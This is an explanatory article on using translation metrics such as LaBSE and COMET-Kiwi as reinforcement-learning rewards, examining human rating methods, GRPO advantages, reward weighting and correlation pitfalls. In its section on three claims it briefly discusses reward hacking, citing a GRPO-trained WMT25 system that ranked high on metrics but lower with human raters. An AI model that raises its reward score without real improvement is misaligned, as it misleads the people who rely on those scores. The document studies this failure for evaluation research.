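# Do translation quality metrics used as reinforcement-learning rewards track human judgements of quality?

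## Human ratings, automatic metrics and reinforcement learning for translation

A machine translation metric is a program that estimates a translation's quality as a number. Developers long used metrics mainly to compare finished systems, because human judgement is slow and expensive. They now also use metrics in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, gets a score (the reward) for each, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. With a suitable metric as the reward, a translation model can train on untranslated text. Whether its translations get better depends on how well the metric agrees with people who read both languages.

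Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used reinforcement learning to train NLLB-200, an open model covering some 200 languages. Their reward averaged two automatic scores: LaBSE, which compares the meaning of source and translation, and COMET-Kiwi, which predicts human ratings. From English to Bengali, the smaller of their two models gained 1.98 points on chrF++, a separate metric with a scale of 0 to 100, to reach 47.54. A bilingual reader then compared old and new translations without knowing which was which. The published percentages work out to 45 sentence pairs, with 22 ties, 14 preferences for the untrained model and 9 for the trained one. With one reader and so few sentences, the difference between 14 and 9 is well within chance, so it doesn't prove that training made the Bengali worse, but there is no sign of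 improvement either. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ rose by 3.94, the reader preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the untrained one in 8%.

### How people rate translations

Translation metrics are judged against human ratings, which can be collected in several ways. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the methods changed at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs large yearly comparisons of systems. Raters scored preserved meaning and fluency separately in 2006 and 2007, later ranked competing outputs, and from 2017 used Direct Assessment (DA), giving each translation a single score from 0 to 100. DA is quick and needs no special training, but the score does not show what was wrong, and it takes many ratings to average out the noise.

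Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), despite its name, is also a human method. A trained expert marks every faulty stretch of the translation and gives each error a category, such as terminology or style, and a severity. A formula then produces the score:

MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

A major error might change the meaning, while a minor one might be a slip of grammar or style. A text with one major error, such as a mistranslation, and two minor ones, such as clumsy phrases, scores −7. Scores have no lower limit and depend on the length of the text. A text with two major errors scores −10, and two copies of it joined together score −20, though the quality is the same.

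Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a compromise. The rater marks errors as major or minor, without assigning error categories, and then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. One German translation in their data mistranslated "collards" as cabbages and "chard" as lard, and scored 17. Another scored 70 after using the verb for entering data to translate "entering" a "burrata dimension". The typical annotator spent 34 seconds on a paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM.

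The Bengali reader used the simplest method, pairwise preference, which means choosing the better of two translations of the same source or declaring a tie. *FiRE* (2026), a benchmark built on human comparisons of six systems' Chinese translations, reports strong agreement between annotators, which it attributes to the task, since comparing two texts on stated criteria is easier and less ambiguous than giving an absolute score. A preference doesn't show how good either translation is, so the preferred one may still be bad.

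Raters who give absolute scores disagree a great deal. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score ten sets of English-to-Japanese translations, with one to four versions of a text on the screen at once. Two raters of the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, and a rater who scored the same translation twice differed from their first score by 8 to 14. With three versions on the screen, the best set averaged 83.2 and the worst 64.5, a gap about as large as the average difference between two raters of the same translation.

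Human raters disagree partly because some mark many more errors than others. In the English-to-German study of Kocmi and colleagues, raters in two MQM campaigns marked 0.53 and 3.37 errors per segment on the same translations (a segment is the unit that gets a score, usually a sentence or a paragraph). The segment scores from the two campaigns correlated at only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.48 for two ESA campaigns. Raters also disagree because those who see only one translation overlook errors that a second version would expose. When Zouhar and colleagues showed raters three versions at once instead of one, the average disagreement fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54.

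It also matters who the raters are. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large MQM study of top systems from WMT 2020, collected ratings from professionals and crowd workers. It found that some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers.

Agreement between annotators also depends on the translations being rated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between annotators of 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for English to Chinese. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic where the task called for Egyptian, and average scores ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, compared with 70.5 to 88.4 for Chinese. Annotators can easily agree when translations differ that much in quality, so the higher correlation does not necessarily mean that the Arabic annotators were more careful. Large differences in quality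 can also produce a high correlation between a metric and human ratings.

### What automatic metrics compare

String metrics measure the overlap between a candidate translation and a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. BLEU, the standard metric for many years, counts shared sequences of up to four words. chrF++ counts shared sequences of up to six characters and up to two words, and combines the proportion of the candidate's sequences that occur in the reference with the proportion of the reference's sequences that occur in the candidate. Counting characters gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending, which suits heavily inflected languages.

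BLEU scores depend on how text is split into words. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues earlier reported drops in BLEU that turned out to come from splitting text at spaces, which Chinese and Japanese hardly use. Measured with character-level splitting, Traditional Chinese shows a BLEU gain of 8.12.

All string metrics can score a wrong translation above a good one, because they measure overlap with the wording of a reference. If the reference is "The meeting was postponed again", the good translation "They put the meeting off once more" has few words in common with it, while "The meeting was not postponed again" adds only one word but means the opposite.

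Learned metrics are meant to overcome this by using a neural network, often trained on human ratings, that can recognise a paraphrase. Reference-based metrics take a human translation as part of their input, while reference-free metrics use only the source and the candidate, a task also known as quality estimation. The WMT25 organisers combined both types because they fail in different ways. Reference-based metrics usually correlate better with human judgements when the reference is good, but in the human evaluation, the professional translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Reference-free metrics don't depend on the quality of a reference, but they can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data, the organisers used chrF++ alone because nobody had established that the learned metrics were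 reliable for them.

Reference-free metrics are practical for training because they don't need reference translations. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used only about 1,000 English sentences with no translations of them, though LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi had already learned from translated text. They kept chrF++ out of the reward and used it afterwards to measure the result. In the Bengali case, chrF++ also rose but the reader saw no gain, which is more interesting than if the model had merely learned to score well on the metrics in its reward.

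Agreement between a metric and people also depends on whether it is measured on single translations (segment level) or on averages over a whole test set (system level), where much of the noise in individual scores cancels out. The difference is large even between two groups of human raters. In the English-to-German study, ESA raters and WMT's MQM experts put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order. On single segments, the rank correlation between the same two groups was only about 0.23 in one ESA campaign and 0.25 in the other, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation. A metric that agrees very well with people at system level may therefore be unreliable on the single sentences that reinforcement learning works on.

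### How GRPO turns scores into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics. It adapts an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected score for a given input. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average score of several outputs for the same input. For translation, one step goes as follows.

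1. The model samples K different translations of one source sentence. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used K = 12, with a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes the candidates more varied than the model's own probabilities would.
2. The metric scores each candidate, giving rewards r₁ to r_K.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage: A = (r − mean) / std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group.
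4. An update to the model's weights makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, more strongly the larger the advantage.

Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far the update moves the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a candidate's probability by more than a set fraction, here 20%, in the direction its advantage favours. The KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, here the model before training. *DeepSeekMath* measures the change that clipping limits relative to the model that sampled the candidates, whereas the equation in Garcia-Estrada and colleagues measures it relative to the model before training. Taken literally, their equation removes the incentive to raise a good candidate's probability further once it is 20% higher than it was before training.

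Here is an invented group of four candidates. In the first column of rewards, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the top candidate gets (0.87 − 0.80) / 0.05 = 1.4.

| Candidate | Reward | Reward plus 0.10 | Gaps shrunk tenfold | Advantage in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.807 | +1.4 |
| b | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.801 | +0.2 |
| c | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.799 | −0.2 |
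| d | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.793 | −1.4 |

Adding 0.10 to every reward raises the mean by 0.10 as well, and the subtraction cancels it:

((r + c) − (mean + c)) / std = (r − mean) / std

So a metric that scores all Yoruba translations too low, or all long sentences too high, does no harm through that bias, because the model learns only from score differences within the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about GRPO in general, and gives it as the reason people often run the method with many samples per input. The drawback is that if a group consists of four bad translations, training still reinforces the one with the highest score.

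The shrunken column is more worrying because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the gaps whatever their size, so a lead of 0.007 over the mean counts as much as a lead of 0.07. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues add 0.0001 to the standard deviation to keep the division stable, but that would only lower 1.4 to about 1.37 in that column. If the four candidates are about equally good and the small gaps are noise in the metric, GRPO trains on that noise almost as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

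When the metric ranks two translations in the wrong order, the update favours the worse one. Suppose readers would prefer c to b, but the metric scores b higher. The update then makes c less likely and b more likely. The effect is small here, but it would be seven times as strong if the metric had confused a with d. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure and a second one, in which the metric gives every candidate the same top score. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that sentence, however much the candidates differ in quality.

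### Three claims in one

"The metric tracks human judgement" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

The least demanding claim is that the metric can rank translations that clearly differ in quality. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues checked this before training, using six versions of each sentence that ranged from the human reference down to nonsense. A metric must pass this test to be useful as a reward, but it may still be poor at telling apart a dozen samples from the same model. The researchers acknowledge that a test on the model's own samples would have been stronger.

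GRPO depends on the metric's ability to rank candidates that are nearly equal in quality, which is harder to establish. Human judgement also helps least with these candidates. The Bengali reader called almost half the pairs a tie, and when people see no difference between two translations, there is no human ranking to check the metric against.

The last claim is that the metric still does both after a model has trained against it. Training favours whatever raises the score, even where the metric is wrong. When the score rises but the translation does not improve, this is usually called reward hacking. A metric that works well on translations from ordinary systems may still fail here, because training may produce kinds of output that those systems never did. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained with GRPO on two learned metrics, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language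 pair. That ranking used close relatives of the same two metrics. Human raters placed the system near the top for Chinese but somewhere between eighth and twelfth for Japanese, and Kocmi and colleagues name the training signal as a possible cause. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, and to release no preliminary ranking by metrics.

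## How LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi score a translation

LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi both use an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) that reflect its meaning. LaBSE encodes the source and the translation separately and measures how similar the two vectors are. COMET-Kiwi encodes them together and predicts the score a human rater would give the translation.

### LaBSE

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, describe LaBSE, which they developed at Google and tested mainly on finding translations in large collections of text. Its encoder has 12 layers and turns a sentence in any of 109 languages into a vector of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1. The score is the cosine of the angle between the source vector s and the candidate vector t. For vectors of length 1 that is just a sum of products:

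LaBSE score = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + s₇₆₈t₇₆₈

Two identical vectors score 1. When Feng and colleagues searched the web for translations, they kept pairs that scored at least 0.6, because a manual check suggested that such pairs were probably full or partial translations.

The encoder first learned to fill in hidden words, using 17 billion single sentences and 6 billion translation pairs. It then learned a ranking task, in a form that goes back to *Improving Multilingual Sentence Embedding using Bi-directional Dual Encoder with Additive Margin Softmax* (2019). A training batch holds 4,096 translation pairs. For each source x, the true translation y has to score higher than the other 4,095 translations in the batch, which act as distractors:

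loss = −log [ e^(s(x, y) − m) / ( e^(s(x, y) − m) + Σ e^(s(x, distractor)) ) ]

Here s(x, y) is the similarity and m is a margin of 0.3. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the true translation, and the loss approaches zero as that translation's similarity rises above that of the other candidates. The margin pushes the model to score the true translation clearly higher than the rest. Similar models trained without a margin picked the right sentence from a large United Nations collection about 60% of the time, compared with 89.5% for LaBSE.

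The distractors are the other sentences in the same batch, so most of them are about something else. If the source is "The meeting was postponed again", a distractor might come from a recipe or a hotel review, and the encoder can reject it by topic alone. A translation of "The meeting was not postponed again" would teach the encoder much more, but the batch will hardly ever contain one. Feng and colleagues suspect that the task is too easy, since a model with twice as many layers did no better. They also tried adding three deliberately similar distractors per sentence for Spanish. Accuracy fell slightly, probably because they had to use smaller batches to make room for the extra sentences, and the released model doesn't use them.

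LaBSE does rather poorly on a benchmark where people rate the similarity of two English sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). Its scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.728, compared with 0.825 for an older multilingual encoder. Feng and colleagues suspect that training on translation pairs made LaBSE good at detecting equivalent meaning but not at grading partial overlap. The United Nations result is some evidence that it can tell similar sentences apart, since a pool of millions of official sentences must contain many that resemble each other. But finding the correct translation in that pool is still easier than choosing between two versions of the same sentence when one has a small error.

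The training also included no examples that taught the encoder to score a clumsy or ungrammatical translation lower than a smooth one with the same content. The "true" translations were themselves of mixed quality. Feng and colleagues set their filter so that human annotators judged 80% of a sample of the accepted pairs to be good. The score doesn't depend on which language the user asked for, because the formula contains only the two vectors. An untranslated copy of the source would therefore get a perfect 1.

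### COMET-Kiwi

*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the candidate and the source into one text before encoding. Every layer can therefore relate words in the candidate to words in the source, which should make a missing "not" easier to detect than comparing two separately encoded vectors. The model then averages the outputs of all layers, using weights learned in training, and uses the vector at the first position to represent the whole pair. A small two-layer network turns this vector into a single score. On the released model's scale, 1 is a perfect translation.

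LaBSE learned from translations alone, but COMET-Kiwi learned from human ratings, mostly Direct Assessment scores. Its training minimises the squared error:

loss = ½ (human rating − predicted rating)²

Some versions of the model also learned to tag each word of the candidate translation as OK or BAD. The ratings reflect fluency and small errors to the extent that the raters considered them. A model trained on these ratings also flagged critical errors in meaning fairly well, without any training for that task. It scored 0.56 for English to German and 0.72 for Portuguese to English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

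A low squared error does not guarantee a good ranking, though. Suppose raters give two translations of a sentence 0.80 and 0.78. A model that predicts 0.78 and 0.80 puts them in the wrong order, but its mean squared error is just 0.0004. A model that predicts 0.70 and 0.68 gets the order right and has a mean squared error of 0.01. COMET-Kiwi's training favours the first model, but the second would be the better reward for GRPO, because an offset shared by the whole group cancels out.

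The ratings come from a limited set of languages. For the 2022 version, Rei and colleagues started with 657,000 ratings from WMT's campaigns of 2017 to 2019, in 24 language pairs that they count but do not list. They then fine-tuned the model on a second collection:

- 26,000 translations from English to Marathi
- 9,000 each from English to German and Chinese
- 9,000 each from Estonian, Nepali, Romanian, Russian and Sinhala to English
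- about 500 each from English to Czech and Japanese, and from Khmer and Pashto to English.

English to Yoruba was one of the pairs in the official test, but there were no ratings to train on.

A year later, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, used more than 940,000 ratings in 38 language pairs and tried encoders with 550 million, 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters. The 2022 model's average rank correlation with human ratings on eight language pairs was 0.485. It rose to 0.529 with the new ratings and an encoder of the same size, and to 0.555 with the largest encoder. Adding the new ratings therefore improved the correlation more than making the encoder almost twenty times as big.

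However, the new ratings helped only the languages they were collected for. At the smallest size, the average correlation rose from 0.475 to 0.550 for the five Indian languages with new ratings, but fell from 0.503 to 0.493 for the other three pairs. The later version of COMET-Kiwi is therefore probably not much better for languages without ratings. These correlations are also calculated over whole test sets with many different source sentences, so a metric can do well partly by giving low scores to translations of difficult sentences. That doesn't help it rank a dozen translations of the same sentence.

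"COMET-Kiwi" can refer to several systems. The one that won most of the 2022 quality estimation task combined six models, and the one entered in that year's metrics task combined two, according to *COMET-22* (2022). The downloadable version is a single model. In the 2022 paper's tests, the six models together averaged 0.666 and the best single model averaged 0.644, so published results may slightly overstate how well the downloadable version performs.

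Garcia-Estrada and colleagues cite both the 2022 and the 2023 COMET-Kiwi papers but don't name the version they used. It is very unlikely to have been the largest, because they trained on a card with 24 GB of memory and that version needs at least 44 GB, according to Unbabel's model card, *wmt23 cometkiwi da xxl*. They report a peak memory use of 4 to 6 GB. If that includes the metric, they probably used the version with the smallest encoder, since 3.5 billion parameters would take up about 7 GB even at two bytes each.

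### Languages in the encoders' training text

Before an encoder learns to score translations, it is pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. It can't be expected to represent a language well if that language was missing from the text. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained on 13 target languages, and two of them, Tibetan and Yoruba, were in the pretraining text of only one of the two encoders.

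| Metric | Encoder | Layers | Languages in pretraining | Tibetan and Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | its own | 12 | 109 | both |
| COMET-Kiwi, 2022 release and smallest 2023 version | InfoXLM | 24 | 94, after 100 in XLM-R | neither |
| COMET-Kiwi 2023, middle size | XLM-R XL | 36 | 100 | neither |
| COMET-Kiwi 2023, largest | XLM-R XXL | 48 | 100 | neither |

The other encoders in COMET-Kiwi descend from XLM-R. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) lists XLM-R's training text by language. The text includes all of the other 11 target languages, but in very different amounts, with 69.3 GiB for Japanese, 2.0 GiB for Basque and 1.6 GiB for Swahili. The larger encoders cover the same languages because Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021) trained them on the same collection in *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*.

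*InfoXLM* (2020) describes a model that starts from XLM-R and is trained further on text in 94 languages and on translations between English and 14 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Swahili and Turkish. Tibetan and Yoruba are missing here too. Unbabel's *WMT22 COMETKiwi DA*, the model card of the 2022 release, warns that results for languages not covered are unreliable. It lists Hausa, Somali and Xhosa as covered, even though these languages were in XLM-R's text but do not appear in InfoXLM's table of its own training text.

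An encoder can sometimes handle a language it wasn't explicitly trained on. Feng and colleagues tested LaBSE on more than 30 such languages, and it found the right English translation 60.5% of the time on average, perhaps because many of them resemble a language in its training data. Yoruba uses Latin letters, but Tibetan has its own script, which none of XLM-R's training languages use, so much of a Tibetan sentence may reach the encoder as a marker for unknown text. Feng and colleagues report this problem for Sinhala, where an older encoder's vocabulary marked 71% of the units as unknown. If this happens to every candidate translation, COMET-Kiwi gets nearly the same input for a good one as for a bad one. That would explain why Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found almost no relation between its Tibetan scores and quality.

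### The hybrid reward

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues average the two scores:

reward = ½ × LaBSE + ½ × COMET-Kiwi

They argue that LaBSE guards against translations that are fluent but unfaithful, while COMET-Kiwi adds a richer signal that is closer to human judgement. This fits how the two models were trained, at least for large departures from the source. There is little reason to expect LaBSE's training to help it catch small ones, such as a wrong number. They compared five weightings on graded translations and chose equal weights as the default for all languages, but did not train with any other weighting.

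Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also checked whether the two scores are redundant. Over 5,060 translations by the untrained model into Basque, Bengali, Yoruba and Traditional Chinese, the scores correlate at r = 0.528. One score therefore accounts for about 28% of the variance in the other, so they are not interchangeable. The researchers also conclude that the combination captures aspects of quality that neither metric covers alone, but the correlation can't show this because its calculation involves no human ratings.

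The same correlation could come from two noisy measures of one thing. If each score correlated at 0.73 with true quality and their errors were independent, they would correlate with each other at 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. Averaging them would still help by cancelling some of the noise, and if the scores had equal spreads, it would raise the correlation with quality to about 0.83. But if the scores differ mostly because of one metric's errors in a language it handles badly, the average tracks quality less well than the better metric alone.

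The figure also pools four languages and many source sentences. If both metrics give low scores to Yoruba translations and high scores to Basque ones, that alone produces a positive correlation, even if the metrics disagree about the candidate translations of every sentence. For GRPO, the correlation among candidates for the same sentence would be more informative.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

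Giving both metrics a weight of one half does not give them an equal say. Take two invented candidates:

| Candidate | LaBSE | COMET-Kiwi | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Difference (A − B) | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

LaBSE gives B the higher score, and COMET-Kiwi gives A the higher score. A ranks higher overall because the gap between the COMET-Kiwi scores is larger. But the two gaps aren't directly comparable, because a LaBSE score is the cosine of an angle and a COMET-Kiwi score is a predicted rating. A gap of 0.08 on one scale doesn't necessarily mean twice as much as a gap of 0.04 on the other.

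Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general rule for rewards that are added together. The correlation between one component and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + c) / (σ σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation within the group, c its covariance with the other components and σ the standard deviation of the total. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.02 for LaBSE and 0.04 for COMET-Kiwi. In a larger group with the same spreads and no relation between the two metrics, LaBSE would correlate with the advantage at 0.45 and COMET-Kiwi at 0.89. If the metrics correlated at 0.528 within the group, the figures would be 0.77 and 0.95. So the imbalance matters most where the metrics disagree, which is also where a second metric should be most useful.

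Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using a reward that added a readability score to BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. With a small Llama model, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, preferred the result to the untrained model's output only 35.6% of the time. Two other base models still beat their untrained versions. Readability also conflicts with accuracy more directly than LaBSE conflicts with COMET-Kiwi, so the hybrid reward is probably less likely to raise one score at the expense of the other.

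Their remedy is to standardise each metric's scores within the group before adding them up. Candidates A and B would then tie, as each wins on one metric by the same standardised amount. The Llama model trained this way scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 on BLEURT, and the judge preferred it to the untrained model 68.8% of the time.

Standardising adds noise to the reward when one of the metrics is uninformative. If COMET-Kiwi gives all Tibetan candidates nearly the same score, the tiny differences are mostly noise and hardly affect a plain average. Standardising would give them as much weight as LaBSE's differences. It therefore makes sense only for languages in which each metric has been tested separately and passed. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues do not report how much each score varied within their groups, so it is unclear which metric had more influence on their models. Anyone planning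 a similar run can check this beforehand by sampling a few hundred groups and comparing the two metrics' standard deviations within them.

### Other possible rewards

MetricX, a family of learned metrics from Google, predicts an error score on a scale like that of MQM, and some versions need no reference. One advantage is that it was trained on experts' error annotations as well as on direct scores.

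xCOMET, a relative of COMET-Kiwi, marks the faulty parts of a translation in addition to scoring it, and works with or without a reference. The marks let a developer see why a candidate lost points. Its model card, Unbabel's *XCOMET XXL*, requires permission for use in a commercial service.

Learned preference models train on comparisons between translations instead of separate ratings. GRRM, for example, ranks all candidates for a source together. This suits GRPO better than predicting a rating for each candidate in isolation.

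An LLM judge is a general language model that scores or compares translations according to written instructions. It can take account of requirements such as target language, terminology or tone, which LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi do not receive as input. In 2023, Rei and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores had an average correlation of 0.319 with human ratings, compared with 0.594 for their best combination of models, although GPT-4 almost matched that combination for English to German. This is weak evidence about the much stronger language models of 2026.

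## Testing a metric on translations of graded quality

A simple way to check a reward metric is to score translations whose order of quality the tester already knows. The tester takes a good translation and damages it slightly, then further, checking whether the score falls each time. This costs very little because it needs no human raters.

### Six versions of each sentence

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues ran this test before training, with 50 English sentences from FLORES-200 for each target language. FLORES-200 is a collection with human translations into about 200 languages. Each sentence had six candidate translations: the human reference (rank 1), four progressively worse versions (ranks 2 to 5), and a nonsensical candidate (rank 6).

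The researchers then correlated the metric's scores with the candidates' ranks. The best candidate has the lowest rank number, so a good metric produces a negative correlation, and −1 is the best possible result. The paper also lists the values without the minus sign, as "discriminability", so −0.93 and 0.93 are the same result.

| Reward | Mean correlation without Tibetan | With Tibetan |
|---|---|---|
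| LaBSE alone | −0.902 | −0.901 |
| Hybrid, equal weights | −0.930 | −0.926 |
| COMET-Kiwi alone | −0.908 | −0.848 |

The published means leave out Tibetan, where COMET-Kiwi's scores have almost no relation to quality. The last column includes it, using the paper's values for each language. The appendix's claim that the values for all combinations of language and weighting exceed 0.81 in absolute value is also true only without Tibetan.

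The weighting results contain a smaller mismatch. The researchers tried five weightings and report means from −0.90 to −0.94, but their table lists only three, none with a mean below −0.930. One of the two missing weightings may therefore have done slightly better than equal weights, which the appendix calls the best.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

These results are Pearson correlations. Pearson's r measures how close the points come to a straight line. For scores x and ranks y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

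r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied after replacing the scores with their ranks, so only their order counts. Kendall's τ compares the candidates two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six candidates make 15 pairs. Since rank 1 is the best, a perfect metric's scores order all 15 pairs opposite to their rank numbers, so τ is −1.

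Pearson suits two quantities measured on a real scale, such as a metric's scores and the human ESA scores that WMT uses to rank metrics in 2026. Spearman or Kendall is better for ranks, which don't show how far apart the translations are in quality. The reference and the first damaged version might differ by one article, and the last readable version and the nonsense by almost everything, but both gaps count as one step. Spearman penalises a candidate that lands far from its place more than it penalises two swapped neighbours. Kendall is easier to interpret, because without ties a τ of −0.6 means that the metric ordered 80% of the pairs correctly.

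One reason to use Pearson's r for GRPO is that it measures how strongly an update favours better translations overall. A candidate's advantage in GRPO is its standardised score, so Pearson's r within a group is the average product of advantage and standardised quality. But this requires a real measure of quality, which the graded test doesn't have.

Pearson correlation is also sensitive to outliers, and the nonsensical candidate in the graded test is an outlier by design. Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023), in *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, mention an earlier proposal to remove outlying systems before calculating the correlation.

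### How a metric can miss differences and still score well

Take an invented metric that recognises only nonsense and gives the six candidates the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The ranks differ from their mean of 3.5 by −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the squares of these add up to 17.5. The squared deviations of the scores add up to 0.833, and the products to −2.5. So

r = −2.5 / √(17.5 × 0.833) = −0.65

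GRPO would give the first five candidates the same advantage, +0.45, and the nonsense −2.24. The model would learn to avoid nonsense, but GRPO would push it as hard towards the worst readable version as towards the reference.

A second metric gives the scores 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. It can't tell rank 1 from rank 2, rank 3 from rank 4, or rank 5 from rank 6. The products now add up to −4 and the squared deviations of the scores to 1:

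r = −4 / √17.5 = −0.96

This correlation is stronger than the hybrid reward's mean of −0.93, even though the metric misses three of the five steps. The table adds three more invented metrics and uses Kendall's τ-b, which corrects for ties.

| Scores for ranks 1 to 6 | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall τ-b | Neighbours in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.58 | 1 of 5 |
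| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.89 | 2 of 5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.77 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.98, 1, 0.49, 0.51, 0, 0.02 | −0.95 | −0.83 | −0.60 | 2 of 5 |
| 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0 | −0.68 | −1 | −1 | 5 of 5 |

The metric in the third row can't distinguish the four damaged versions from one another, yet its Pearson correlation is still −0.85. The metric in the fourth row puts three neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than tying them as the second metric does, but the correlation hardly changes. The last metric orders every pair correctly, but its correlation is only −0.68 because its scores drop by 0.01 four times and then by 0.96.

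So a mean of −0.93 doesn't show whether the metric can tell neighbouring levels apart. Uneven gaps can weaken the correlation even when the metric makes no mistakes.

Switching to a rank correlation helps with the fourth and fifth rows, but not with the second, where Spearman is also −0.96. The treatment of ties matters too. Another version of Kendall, τ-c, gives the second metric a perfect −1, although the metric leaves three pairs tied. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses τ-c to compare COMET scores with human ratings, but exact ties in COMET scores are rare, so their treatment matters much less there.

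The same problem affects the comparison between the hybrid reward and its two parts. Suppose one metric scores the six candidates 1, 0.96, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0. Each has a Pearson correlation of −0.88. Their average has a correlation of −0.98, because the first metric's scores drop mostly at the end and the second's mostly at the start, so the averaged scores fall in nearly a straight line. But all three put every pair in the right order, so averaging does not improve the rank correlation. The hybrid's lead of 0.02 to 0.03 could come from better ordering, more even spacing, or both.

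### Pooling sentences or averaging them

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues don't say how they calculated one correlation from the 50 sentences in each language. They could have done it in at least three ways: by pooling all 300 scores into one calculation, by calculating a correlation for each sentence and averaging the 50 results, or by averaging the scores at each rank and correlating the six averages.

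In an invented example, a metric gives six translations of one sentence, ordered from best to worst, scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. It gives six translations of a second sentence, in the same order, scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The correlation between rank and score is −1 for each sentence, so the average is also −1. Pooling the 12 scores gives a correlation of −0.75, because the best translation of the second sentence scores no higher than the fourth-best translation of the first. GRPO compares only translations of the same sentence, so the average is more relevant.

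Real metrics have such offsets between sentences. When Zouhar, Chen and colleagues scored empty translations with COMET-Kiwi, the score varied with the source sentence. If the −0.93 is pooled across sentences, the correlation within sentences is probably somewhat stronger.

The result would be much less impressive if the researchers averaged the scores at each rank before calculating the correlation, because random errors on single sentences mostly cancel out over 50 of them. A metric with a pooled correlation of −0.70 would reach about −0.99 after averaging, if its scores fall evenly from rank to rank and its errors are independent. The stronger correlation would be very weak evidence that the metric is reliable on a single sentence.

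*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations at five quality levels in nine translation directions, and found that translations of equal quality got different scores in different languages. These offsets make an average over languages misleading, although GRPO cancels them.

### Accuracy for each step

The second metric's weakness becomes obvious if the test also reports how often it gets each neighbouring pair right:

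accuracy for step k = share of sentences in which rank k scores higher than rank k + 1

This gives five percentages, from "reference against lightly damaged" to "badly damaged against nonsense". If ties count as wrong, the second metric gets 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%. If ties count as half, each 0% becomes 50%, the same as guessing, so a report should specify which rule it uses. Recalculating the correlation without the nonsensical candidate is a weaker remedy. It reveals the problem with the first metric, whose other five scores are identical, but the second metric still has a correlation of −0.94.

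The early steps matter most for a model that already translates well, since its candidates will rarely include nonsense. A metric that scores 99% on the last step and 55% on the first can keep a model from producing nonsense, but probably can't improve good output much.

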